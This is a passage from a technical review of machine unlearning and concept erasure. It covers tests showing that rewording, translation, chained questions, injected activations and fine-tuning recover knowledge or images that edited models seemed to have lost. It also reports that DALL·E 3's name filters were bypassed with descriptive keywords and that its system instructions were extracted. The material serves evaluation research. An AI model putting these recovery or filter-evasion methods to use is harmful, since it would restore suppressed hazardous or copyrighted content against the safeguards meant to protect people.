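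A small rewording can change the probability of the correct name. After unlearning, it was 0.83 for a request beginning "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku", which also gave the birth date, and 0.62 for a "What is" question with the same details in a different order. Both describe the author, and unlearning blocked neither. Replacing a name with another expression for the same person is also one of the types, but it isn't ranked, so the ranking provides no evidence about aliases.

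Changing the alphabet had a much larger effect. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers in the usual Devanagari script. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in Devanagari. Across 318 facts, both SimNPO and RMU suppressed answers much more when the test used the same script as the unlearning. The two versions of a question have the same words in the same order and are pronounced alike, but they share almost no tokens, so this is a clear case of an edit acting on the form of a question.

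How a model learned a fact may also affect how easily the fact can be removed. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, using either one sentence per fact or several paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts with GA or by subtracting a task vector, which is the change in weights from training a copy of the model heavily on the forget set. The models trained on paraphrases did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, although paraphrases might be expected to create more routes to a fact and so make it harder to remove. Perhaps several wordings lead a model to store the fact in one shared form, which an edit using any of those wordings can then change.

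The count overstates the benefit of paraphrasing. Half of the comparisons use a score that favours models which knew the facts better to begin with, and training on paraphrases made models know them better. The other half use a score that adjusts for this, where 0.5 means that wanted and unwanted facts disappear at the same rate, and higher is better. Paraphrasing changed the adjusted score by between −0.04 and +0.10.

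Erasure was harder when the training text mixed facts to be erased with facts to be kept. For short biographies of this kind, the adjusted score was mostly close to 0.5. It rose by about 0.1 when the biographies stated each fact in its own sentence. Ordinary web pages are much more like the mixed biographies. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to facts learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

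### Other languages

The largest part of Skow and colleagues' benchmark covers translation, with 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which have few resources for training models. They taught the facts to small models from three families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3), each in one of 27 languages, which gave 81 models. They used three methods to make the models unlearn the facts in the same language, then translated the question, or both the question and the answer. The table shows the percentage of access that remained, and its last column is for the language where the most remained.

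| Method | Nothing translated | Question translated | Both translated | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.8 | 9.0 | 18.2 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 0.3 | 3.6 | −10.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | −0.2 | 8.9 | 36.5 | 75.4 |

A negative figure means that the edited model gives the correct answer less probability than a matching model that was never trained on the fact. GradDiff therefore overshot in many languages. In others the model retained the facts, but GradDiff's average doesn't show this.

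Translating only the question restored little access to the erased knowledge. Access returned mainly when the answer was also in another language, which suggests that the edits act largely on the words of the answer. This follows from the losses of SimNPO and GradDiff, which lower the probability of particular answer tokens. RMU's loss has no such term, but its forget text contains the answers, so their tokens can also trigger the misdirected activations.

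The language in which unlearned facts remained most accessible varies by method. For RMU, it was Russian in 27 of 70 models and English in 10, so unlearning a fact in Turkish, for example, can leave it available in English. For SimNPO, no language stood out, and the most frequent, Kannada, ranked first in only 5 of the 70. Many of the worst languages by this measure are low-resource, but Russian and Chinese also appear for all three methods.

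These models were trained on the facts in only one language, and the facts had not spread far to the others. Before unlearning, a model had meaningful access to the facts in just over half of the other languages when it had to answer in them. A real model's training data describes a famous person in dozens of languages. Skow and colleagues came closer to this in a second experiment, where they trained models on each fact in six languages and then unlearned it with SimNPO in only one. On average, the models kept 72% to 88% of their access in the other five languages, depending on the model and the set of languages.

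The obvious remedy is to unlearn in all six. That cut the share of generated answers that fully gave away the fact to 14%, from 55% when only English was used, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. Skow and colleagues therefore looked for a few languages that would cover the rest. Their method, COVER, compares how a model represents harmless sentences in different languages. For languages $s$ and $t$, the margin $M_{s \to t}$ is the average similarity between a sentence in $s$ and its translation in $t$, minus its similarity to the closest wrong sentence. If $S$ is the set of languages used for unlearning and $T$ the set of remaining ones, the predicted coverage is

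$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

Each remaining language therefore contributes to $F$ through its best match in $S$. The simple version picks the set with the highest $F$. The full version ranks the sets by several such features, weighted according to earlier unlearning runs. It chose the same languages as the simple version for two of the three model families.

When COVER chose three of the six languages, it reduced the remaining access in the other three by 8% to 27% compared with the average choice, but 27% to 45% of the original access was still left. The 8% reduction, for Llama, is smaller than the variation between training runs. On real news articles with human translations, the reductions were smaller, at 1% to 6%. In a test of generated answers across all six languages, about half the answers still disclosed at least part of a fact.

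The case against unlearning in every language is also weaker than it first looks. Unlearning in the best three languages, chosen in hindsight, left full disclosure at 20% and gibberish at 13%. Adding the other three lowered full disclosure by another six percentage points and raised gibberish by four. Many engineers would accept that trade-off with six languages, but with 174 the cost of translation alone might rule it out.

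### Recognising the topic

Another way to handle rewording is to leave the model unchanged and detect forbidden questions, whatever their form. Pan and Wang's ICCU sorts the forget set into clusters and has a language model write a rule for each cluster describing what to refuse. A separate multilingual encoder then checks whether each incoming question is close to any cluster. If it is, a language model uses the nearest rules to decide whether to refuse.

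Pan and Wang compared ICCU with a simple guardrail classifier trained on a language model's vectors for forbidden and permitted questions. The table shows the share of questions each refused in the test with the largest forget set, which was a tenth of TOFU. The last column shows how often ICCU refused permitted questions.

| Form of the question | Classifier | ICCU | ICCU, permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
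| Original | 100% | 92.5% | 0.6% |
| Paraphrased | 92.0% | 94.0% | 1.4% |
| French | 49.2% | 93.8% | 1.8% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 92.5% | 1.0% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 94.5% | 4.9% |

Paraphrasing barely affected either system. The classifier failed on translated questions, and Pan and Wang attribute ICCU's better result to its multilingual encoder. The results on the original questions favour the classifier because it had trained on labelled examples of both kinds of question.

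These figures measure recognition, not forgetting. Pan and Wang ran this test on models that had never learned about the invented authors, because the system only had to decide whether to refuse. They say that ICCU leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it is similar to the input checks that can be placed in front of an image model. The results do show that a system can recognise a topic across wordings and languages, at least when the question is directly about the topic. A harder test would use questions that are only indirectly about the topic, such as one about a forbidden author's home town that would let the user infer something about the author.

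### Chains of facts

An engineer might remove the fact that Anna is Ben's aunt but leave the facts that Carla is Ben's mother and that Anna is Carla's sister. A user can then recover the removed fact by asking for the sister of Ben's mother, or the model can combine the two remaining facts without being asked to. Questions that require combining facts are called "multi-hop", while "single-hop" questions ask for one fact directly.

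Qian and colleagues built a benchmark of multi-hop questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. One type chains two facts, one refers to the subject by an alias, and one asks for the remaining option after ruling out others. They reported how much each edit reduced accuracy relative to the unedited model. The table shows these results as normalised recovery for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Single-hop | Alias | Chain | Elimination |
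|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 28% | 31% | 17% | 67% |
| NPO | 28% | 40% | 39% | 69% |
| Task vector | 41% | 60% | 37% | 65% |
| RMU | 78% | 18% | 67% | 19% |

The results give no simple ranking of the routes. Across three models and six methods, chained questions leaked more than single-hop questions in 10 of 18 cases and aliases did in 11, close to the half expected by chance. Elimination questions were more consistent for GA, NPO and task vectors, leaking more in eight of nine cases and equally in the ninth.

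Low scores on alias questions do not necessarily show that a model has lost the facts. In the RMU row, the model failed most of these questions but still answered most of the direct ones, so it had the facts. More likely, the edit had damaged its ability to follow longer questions.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model can answer correctly without remembering the fact. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, the fact to forget is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question is on which continent he held citizenship. A model that knows nothing about him could guess Europe from his name. Some elimination questions may supply the options themselves, so a model could answer them by reading carefully. One question from the Harry Potter set is close to pure logic. The model is told that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that Entity X won't, and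 must work out what follows. GA removes 89% of a model's accuracy on questions of that type, so it has probably removed some of the model's ability to reason.

Qian and colleagues also applied three recovery procedures to questions that the edited models seemed to have forgotten. The table gives the share recovered, averaged over the three procedures and three models.

| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
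|---|---|---|
| GA | 60% | 65% |
| NPO | 51% | 53% |
| Task vector | 34% | 40% |
| PALU | 22% | 32% |
| RMU | 41% | 44% |
| Attention shifting | 63% | 59% |

PALU makes the model's top predictions at the start of a sensitive answer more equally likely, and attention shifting trains the model to attend less to important words in the forget set. Multi-hop recovery was higher in 40 of the 54 comparisons. Qian and colleagues conclude that edits mostly suppress direct retrieval and leave deeper connections intact.

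The high single-hop figures support them more than the gap does. The unedited models answered 82% to 85% of single-hop questions but only 61% to 66% of multi-hop ones. A model that answers a question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others can seem to forget the answer and then recover it. One of the procedures allows five attempts and counts a single success, so a model that guesses has a good chance of passing a question about continents. Running the same procedures on a model trained without the facts would show how much of the recovery is luck.

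Even that comparison would not settle whether a fact the model can deduce counts as leakage. A model that had never read that Anna is Ben's aunt could still deduce it from the facts about Carla, and Skow and colleagues' measure wouldn't count that as leakage. Under the benchmark Eval-DU, as Qian and colleagues describe it, an edit fails if the model's remaining facts logically imply the deleted one. To pass, the engineer must also delete Carla's relationship to Ben or to Anna, although nobody asked for that. The weaker standard may satisfy someone who wants their own records removed, but making a fact unobtainable requires the stronger one, which means also deleting some true and harmless facts.

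### How the routes compare with those for images

Aliases are similar to the synonyms used in the image tests, where recovery was higher from synonyms than from names in all but a few cases. Language-model results are more mixed. ERUF and ReGLU show the same pattern, OPT-OUT shows the reverse, and Qian and colleagues' results include both. This may be partly because a forget set already contains many sentences about the target, including descriptions, whereas UCE receives a single phrase.

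A description can stand in for an erased name in both image and language models, but how well this works depends on the model's capability. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could hardly draw a celebrity from a description, whereas Qwen3-8B can identify Musk from one fact, write his name and continue from there.

Adding an adjective to "bird" resembles rewording a question while keeping the name, and in both cases a small change can restore part of the target. Subtypes, such as "car" for "vehicle", fit less well when the target is a person, because a fact such as a birthplace is not a kind of person. Subtypes would matter for a topic such as virology, which has branches that a forget set can miss.

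Language-model tests provide much better evidence about translation, because the image benchmarks described above use English prompts. Those benchmarks also have no real equivalent of deduction, since an image model can combine a mouse with Disney's style but doesn't derive one stated fact from two others.

Language models also have a problem with outputs that image models don't. A picture of a dog is the same whether the prompt was in English or Spanish, but a language model can state a fact in any language and in any words. An edit that suppresses one form of the answer can therefore leave the others, and it can also block the same words where they are harmless. FaithUn, another benchmark that Qian and colleagues describe, tests for the second fault with 4,671 questions about unrelated facts that share an answer with the target. For example, a model that has unlearned that one actor is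 American should still be able to say that another actor is American.

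## Tests of what the edited model still contains

All the tests so far give an edited model words and check its output. An image model can fail to draw the target in every one of these tests and still be able to draw it, because the prompt is only one of its inputs. Its denoising network also receives a partly denoised latent, and each layer passes activations (the numbers it computes) to the next. A researcher can change the latent or the activations without changing the prompt.

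The picture that appears in place of the target doesn't settle the matter either. Given a random string such as "asdf hjasfk", a diffusion model still draws something coherent. If an edited model draws an empty field for "image of a dog", it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or the word "dog" may now have no more effect than the random string. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tried to tell these cases apart. (They are a different team from MACE's developers.)

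### Avoidance and destruction

Bayes' rule splits the probability that a model draws picture $x$ for prompt $c$ into two factors:

$$P(x|c) \propto P(x)\,P(c|x)$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that the model draws $x$ without any prompt, and $P(c|x)$ measures how well the prompt fits the picture. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues use "avoidance" for edits that interfere with guidance, the process that steers a picture towards its prompt. Roughly, avoidance changes $P(c|x)$. The name no longer leads to a church, but the model can still draw one if something else steers it there. Destruction lowers $P(x)$ for churches, so they become unlikely whatever the prompt. ESD's original goal was destruction in this sense, but its training constrains the noise estimates only for the name.

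The comparison covers seven methods, including UCE, both forms of ESD, and RECE. The other three act more directly on the concept itself. Gradient ascent (GA) and the task vector method work as they do in language models, with 500 pictures of the target as the forget set. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the target back and trains against them. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased object in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over ten object classes. The last column shows how often the edited models could still draw other things.

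| Model | From the name | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | | 78.0% | 78.0% | | |
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
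| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| GA | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

### Finishing a picture that another model began

In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model runs the rest from the unfinished latent. When the original model runs 5 steps, UCE's rate rises from 4.4% to 42.7%, a normalised recovery of 55%. When it runs 10, recovery is 80%.

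The unfinished latent already contains information about the target, which weakens the test. Because the early steps fix a picture's layout, the latent may hold the outline of a church, and a model could finish it with only a general ability to draw stone and windows. STEREO's rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model does five more steps, so the amount of information supplied affects the rate.

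GA offers a rough check on this. Its models were given the same kind of latents and finished them as the target in 1.1% and 3.2% of cases, so an early outline does not turn into a church regardless of which model completes it. General damage can't explain these low rates, because GA's models still drew other concepts 52% of the time. However, the edited models finished the pictures with the original prompt, and GA's models had been trained specifically against prompts for the target, so they may have turned a half-drawn church into something else. Repeating the test with an empty prompt would help separate the two explanations.

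In the inpainting test, the edited model fills in a white square covering the middle 19% of a picture of the target. Afterwards the classifier recognised the target in 62% to 69% of pictures for all seven methods, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These scores may be weak evidence that the methods failed, because the classifier also received the 81% of the picture outside the square. A model that filled the square with grey might score nearly as high.

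Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well the filled square alone matched the target's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. These differences are hard to interpret, because the pictures GA produces from an ordinary prompt with the name score 24.3 even though the classifier almost never finds the target in them. The sample pictures are more persuasive for the task vector model, which did well in the completion test but filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

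### Adding noise

Another of their tests adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the sampler moves further from its usual path. This has an advantage over giving the model an unfinished picture, because random noise carries no information about churches. But the selection step introduces some, because CLIP picks the picture most similar to the target from 24 made per prompt with different noise settings. The rates in the table's noise column are for these selected pictures, so comparing them with single attempts from the name is unfair.

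In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise test on their own set of edited models. The test brought back the target in 4% of cases with one setting and in 39% when they kept the best of 24 settings. Much of the apparent recovery therefore comes from trying many settings.

In a simpler and perhaps more worrying comparison, the appendix of the earlier paper reports that the edited models rarely drew the target with a sampler that adds no noise. With a standard sampler that adds noise, they drew it in 13% of cases for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. Anyone running an open model can choose the sampler, so even a leakage rate for the canonical name holds only for the sampler used in the test.

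The paper also sketches a proof that noise gives an edited model a positive probability of drawing the erased concept. But the proof assumes that some trace of the concept remains in the model, which is the point in dispute. The result is also very weak, because a sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step gives every possible picture some tiny probability, even in a model that has never learned about churches.

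Searches for a learned input brought back the target even more often, in 71% of pictures after UCE but 6% after STEREO. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) also found starting noise from which edited models generate erased concepts.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues conclude that most existing methods work by avoidance. The completion results support this for UCE, RECE and both forms of ESD, though it is unclear how much of the target the latent supplied. The other three methods resisted more of the tests, but they also did the most damage to other concepts. It is therefore uncertain how much they destroyed the target and how much they made the model worse at drawing in general.

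### Adding a concept's direction inside the network

Shi and colleagues, who include the developers of EMMA, introduce SAE-Audit, which changes the model's activations but leaves the prompt and starting noise alone. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary has four times as many directions as the layer has dimensions, and the SAE can use at most 32 at once. Researchers call these directions features because many of them respond to something recognisable, such as fur.

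The SAEs learn only from the original model's activations. Shi and colleagues then run both models on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, one with the target and one with a substitute, such as a cat and a dog. For each feature, they record how much more active it is for the cat than for the dog. At three places in the denoising network, they select the ten features whose difference was large and consistent in the original model but shrank most after the erasure. While the edited model generates a picture, they add these features back:

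$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma \odot (W_d\,\pi)$$

Here $h$ is the edited model's activation, $W_d$ is the dictionary, and $\pi$ holds the original model's differences for the selected features and zeros for the rest. The factor $\sigma$ converts the result to the layer's usual scale. The strength $\alpha$ comes from a search on separate scenes. The method adds the same vector at every position and step, so the vector can't specify where in the picture the cat should go.

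Shifting activations in any direction might produce odd results, so as a control, Shi and colleagues assign the same values to randomly chosen features and add those at the same strength. They test only pictures in which the original model drew the target and the edited model did not, so the edited model's detection rate with nothing added is essentially zero. The table gives the detection rate with the target's direction, then with the random one.

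| Target | Original model | ESD-x | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74%, 0% | 76%, 0% | 62%, 0% |
| Truck | 100% | 96%, 4% | 62%, 0% | 34%, 0% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71%, 6% | 59%, 5% | 77%, 0% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 94%, 0% | 78%, 0% | 91%, 0% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9%, 3% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 0% |

Across six erasure methods and 13 targets, 67 combinations had enough suitable pictures to test. The paper counts a target as recovered if its direction beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points and passes a statistical test. By this rule, objects and nudity were recovered in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles, characters and logos in only 14 of 39. All five recovered style combinations involved Seurat, and the detector may have been responding to dots of paint in general.

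These counts are generous because they use the better of two methods for choosing places in the network, and the second method reused test scenes whose results were already known, so Shi and colleagues call the results exploratory. They then set the procedure in advance and used new scenes to test whether cats could be recovered after UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the cat direction and in none with the random one. It found a cat in only 21 of 48 pictures from the original model on the same prompts, so normalised recovery was 33% (7 of 21). The gain was about 15 percentage points, below the paper's threshold for recovery.

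Three people also rated a sample of pictures from this combination and recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the cat direction and 2 of 20 with the random one, so the effect is not only a detector error. But elsewhere the detector's test can be far too easy to pass. In one set of tests, bicycles came back in every picture, but bicycle frames were repeated across the image and the person in the prompt was nearly always missing.

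### What did the test supply?

The random direction controls for the effect of disturbing the network, but not for the information that the cat direction contains. That information can be enough to produce a cat when the prompt doesn't ask for one. When Shi and colleagues added an early version of the cat direction to a model edited with ESD-x and used prompts for dogs, a detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 with a random direction and 2 with no intervention.

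This weakens the claim that the edited model still "contains" the cat, but doesn't refute it. The vector is the same everywhere in the picture and has no layout, so the network's weights must still turn it into ears, legs and a body in sensible places. A natural reading is that the edit removed the link between "cat" and the features but left intact the weights that draw cats from those features. The other is that the network assembled a cat from general knowledge of furry animals, using instructions supplied by the test. Shi and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

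Comparing the edited model with one that had never learned the target would help show whether the edited model still contains it. Suppose a version of Stable Diffusion trained without any churches successfully completed 40% of half-drawn churches, because it could draw towers and windows. UCE's 42.7% would then be almost no evidence that the edited model had retained the concept of a church. If the version trained without churches completed only 5%, UCE's result would be good evidence. Neither team reports such a comparison.

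Retraining from scratch would not provide a fair comparison for SAE-Audit. Two networks trained separately arrange their activations differently, so a direction from one has no particular meaning in the other, and the comparison would probably fail for that reason alone. A better design might train a copy of a finished model on an invented object and then erase the object from the copy. The original model would be the control, and its activations would be similar enough to compare with the copy's before and after the erasure.

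Null results are just as easy to misread, because a style that scores zero may still be recoverable. Monet's style scored zero after ESD-u and after all five methods, listed above or in the full comparison, that left enough pictures to test. But adding the plain average difference in activations, without selecting SAE features, brought the style back in 88% of pictures after ESD-u. That figure is far above the original model's 47%, and the pictures had the brushwork without the composition, so the detector was apparently responding to the texture.

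A null result can also come from testing the wrong part of the network. After erasure with ESD-x, Van Gogh's style did not return even when Shi and colleagues copied the original model's activations into selected locations in the network at every step. Fine-tuning the edited model under the original's guidance did restore the style. The null result therefore applied to those locations, and the model could still readily acquire or recover the style in another way.

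### Fine-tuning brings concepts back

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested ten object classes with two kinds of brief fine-tuning. One reverses ESD's training, pushing the noise estimates towards the erased name. After 200 steps, the detection rate on models edited with ESD rose from 0.5% to 76.7%, slightly above the original model's 74.9%. On models edited with UCE, it rose from 11.2% to 48.8%. In a timing test, restoring an erased cassette player took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

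The other kind is DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few example pictures. It raised the rate to 47.0% after ESD and 58.3% after UCE. This is weak evidence that anything had survived, since people use DreamBooth to add things that a model can't draw. The first kind may have the same flaw. Liu and Zhang's formula doesn't make clear whether the target noise estimates come from the original model or the edited one. If they come from the original, the fine-tuning copies the concept back into the edited model.

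Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures is a much better test. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. They also erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on other objects. The table shows how often the erased targets appeared before and after this fine-tuning, for five of the seven methods tested. EraseDiff is another method that fine-tunes the model to erase a concept.

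| Method | Celebrities before, after | Objects before, after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14%, 95% | 19%, 99% |
| EraseDiff | 0%, 69% | 0.2%, 99.5% |
| SalUn | 36%, 94% | 83%, 91% |
| MACE | 4%, 39% | 4.5%, 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1%, 0.4% | 2.3%, 3.0% |

Training on pictures of other people cannot teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like. When her face returns after such training, most of what the model needs to draw her must still have been in the edited weights. This is the clearest evidence here that an erasure left the target in place. The erasure can also fail without an attacker, because a developer who erases a celebrity from a model and later trains it to make better portraits could undo the erasure by accident.

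Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest why. In a simplified linear model, they prove that some of the concept must return whenever fine-tuning's changes overlap with the directions the erasure suppressed. Portraits of different people presumably share many of these directions.

UCE hardly changed in the fine-tuning test, which on its own would make it look like the most thorough method in the table. But it did worst of the seven methods in the completion test, so resistance to one kind of recovery is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another.

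Language models show a similar effect. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes fine-tuning unlearned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, rose for five of the six unlearning methods. For one of the five, GradDiff, general knowledge scores also rose, so the model had probably just become more capable overall. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine when read in full. The rest had contradictory reasoning or were gibberish, so the multiple-choice score greatly overstated how much knowledge had returned.

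### Knowledge stored in language models

In a language model, researchers can look for traces of a topic directly in the weights. Part of each layer computes a sum

$$\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

in which the vectors $v_i$ are fixed weights and the coefficients $m_i(x)$ depend on the text $x$. An unlearning method could change the vectors, or it could leave them alone and make the model use them less.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked at which words such vectors make more likely and so identified "concept vectors", each tied to a particular topic. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. When they damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to attack.

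That last step rules out the possibility that the vector that survived unlearning is an irrelevant leftover. The knowledge disappears when the vector is removed, which shows that the model had been relying on it. The approach works best for topics that have a vector of their own and may miss a fact that is spread over many vectors. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, turn the same idea into an erasure method, PISCES, which edits the directions in the weights that encode a concept.

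*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes an earlier study with a matching result, in which unlearning by fine-tuning changed the coefficients in the final layers but left the stored vectors intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures more generally that existing methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the knowledge in the hidden states, the activations passed between layers.

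Lee and colleagues also make the comparison missing from the image tests. Like Skow and colleagues, they compare a fully trained model, an unlearned one and one that never learned the target facts. While the fully trained model is predicting an answer, they replace its hidden state at one layer with that of one of the other two models. If the replacement lacks the fact, the probability of the right answer should fall.

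Let $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{never}}$ be the fall in log-probability at layer $l$ when the replacement comes from the model that never learned the facts, and $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{unl}}$ the fall when it comes from the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score is

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\mathrm{never}} \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\Delta_l^{\mathrm{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\mathrm{never}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\mathrm{never}}}$$

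where clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and the sums cover only layers where the model that never learned the facts makes a noticeable difference. If the two falls at a layer are 2.0 and 0.5, that layer counts as 25% erased. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is fully intact, and 1 means that the unlearned model's hidden states are no more use for the answer than those of a model that never had it.

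In models whose training history is known, the score roughly matches the share of target facts the model never saw. Versions of a small Llama model that had never seen 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the facts scored 0.00, 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, though the last is 1 by definition. Another test used 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that hadn't. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 72% for word overlap as measured by ROUGE. The depth of erasure also varied with the type of prompt within a single method, much as the tests of rewording would suggest.

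A high score can be misleading because any replacement that spoils the answer counts as a sign of erasure, even if the replacement hidden state contains the fact in a scrambled form. RMU, which misdirects hidden states, might therefore score well at the layers it disturbs even if a little fine-tuning could undo the effect. The comparison also requires a model that never learned the facts. Making one takes an extra round of fine-tuning for TOFU's invented authors, but for Harry Potter or virology it would mean repeating pretraining without the material.

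Even a perfect match would show only that the model had lost what it learned from the listed data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) calls this "data untraining" and distinguishes it from removing a concept. CommonCanvas illustrates the difference because it can still draw Mickey Mouse.

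## What happens in deployed products

In the tests so far, researchers knew which edit they had made and could run the same prompts on the unedited model. Outsiders testing a commercial product don't know what was edited and can't run the unedited model. The company may block words in the prompt, rewrite the prompt with a language model, edit the image model and screen the finished picture, and it seldom says which. If a prompt that doesn't mention Spider-Man produces a picture of him, an erasure may have been incomplete, a filter may have missed him, or the company may never have tried to keep him out.

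Film studios suing the image service Midjourney don't seem to expect erasure. One of their complaints, Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), lists three ways a service could protect the studio's characters: leave its works out of the training data, reject prompts that ask for the characters, or screen the outputs. The list doesn't include editing a trained model. Some companies may do that anyway, but a character appearing in a product's output doesn't show that anyone had tried to erase it.

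### Characters without their names

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of how image generators come to draw copyrighted characters. They chose 50 characters from films, cartoons and video games, and used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, to judge whether each output was recognisably the character. They call prompting with the character's name "character name anchoring", and prompting with keywords or a description that omits the name "indirect anchoring".

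On the open model Playground v2.5, names produced about 60% of the characters and 60-word descriptions of their appearance about 48%. Nobody had erased anything from this model, so both figures are base rates. They are much closer together than EMMA's base rates for celebrities, whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 could hardly draw from short descriptions. The models and the descriptions differ, but a costume is also much easier to put into words than a face. (EMMA's brand logos fell in between.)

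GPT-4 wrote 100 descriptions of each character, and He et al. ranked them by how close their embeddings were to that of the character's name. The closest descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters, and the most distant produced 16.

Short lists of keywords worked too. Five words that often appear beside a character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, did almost as well as the 60-word descriptions, and twenty did better. For Mario, two generic words were enough. Words chosen from captions mostly did better than words chosen from collections of plain text, which fits Fuchi and Takagi's explanation that a phrase evokes whatever it accompanied in training. Misspelt names generally failed, even with small errors, so a prompt that looks very like the name can work less well than a few ordinary words.

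He and colleagues also tried DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image product at the time. It refused prompts that named Mario or Batman and displayed a message about its content policy, but it drew both characters from descriptive keywords. Some of the 60-word descriptions also got past its safeguards. These examples show that checking prompts for names didn't stop the product from drawing the characters. They don't show how often this happened, and they are a poor guide to products in late 2026, which use models that follow descriptions better and also have newer checks.

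### Rewriting the prompt

DALL·E 3 also used a language model to rewrite each request to comply with OpenAI's policies. He et al. simulated this step by giving GPT-4 the instructions that users had extracted from the product. On Playground v2.5, rewriting cut the number of characters detected from 30 to 14 out of 50.

The rewritten prompt for "Mario" shows why so many characters still appeared. It omitted his name but kept the red cap, blue overalls and bushy moustache, a description that could still lead to him. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the top LAION keywords, 0.67 on average compared with 0.39 for those that didn't.

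A company that combined prompt rewriting with a name-level edit could make the edit less effective. The edit works best when the prompt contains the name, but the rewriter would replace the name with a long description. In EMMA, MACE did worst on everyday objects when given this kind of prompt. A rewriter that also left out the distinctive features would avoid the problem, but the user would get less of what they asked for.

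The other measure that He and colleagues tested was the negative prompt, a second text that tells the sampler what to avoid. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt $p$ and once with the negative prompt $n$, and the sampler uses

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,n) + w\left[\epsilon(x_t,p) - \epsilon(x_t,n)\right]$$

where $w$ is usually well above 1. If the two estimates at some point are 13 and 15 and $w = 3$ (invented numbers), the result is $15 + 3 \times (-2) = 9$, which is further from the negative prompt's 15 than the user's own prompt would have gone. ESD trains a similar push into the weights, but for one chosen name. A negative prompt applies the push while the model is drawing, whatever the user typed.

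The table shows how many of the 50 characters GPT-4V detected, averaged over three runs. "Caption keywords" are the five most frequent LAION words. The row with ten keywords adds five chosen for how similar their embeddings are to the name's.

| Negative prompt | User's prompt is the name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
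| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Name and five caption keywords | 20.7 | 5.0 |
| Name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Combining rewriting with a negative prompt reduced the count from 30 to about 5, a normalised recovery of 16%. The pictures also kept the general traits of what the user asked for, such as being a cartoon mouse, slightly better than before.

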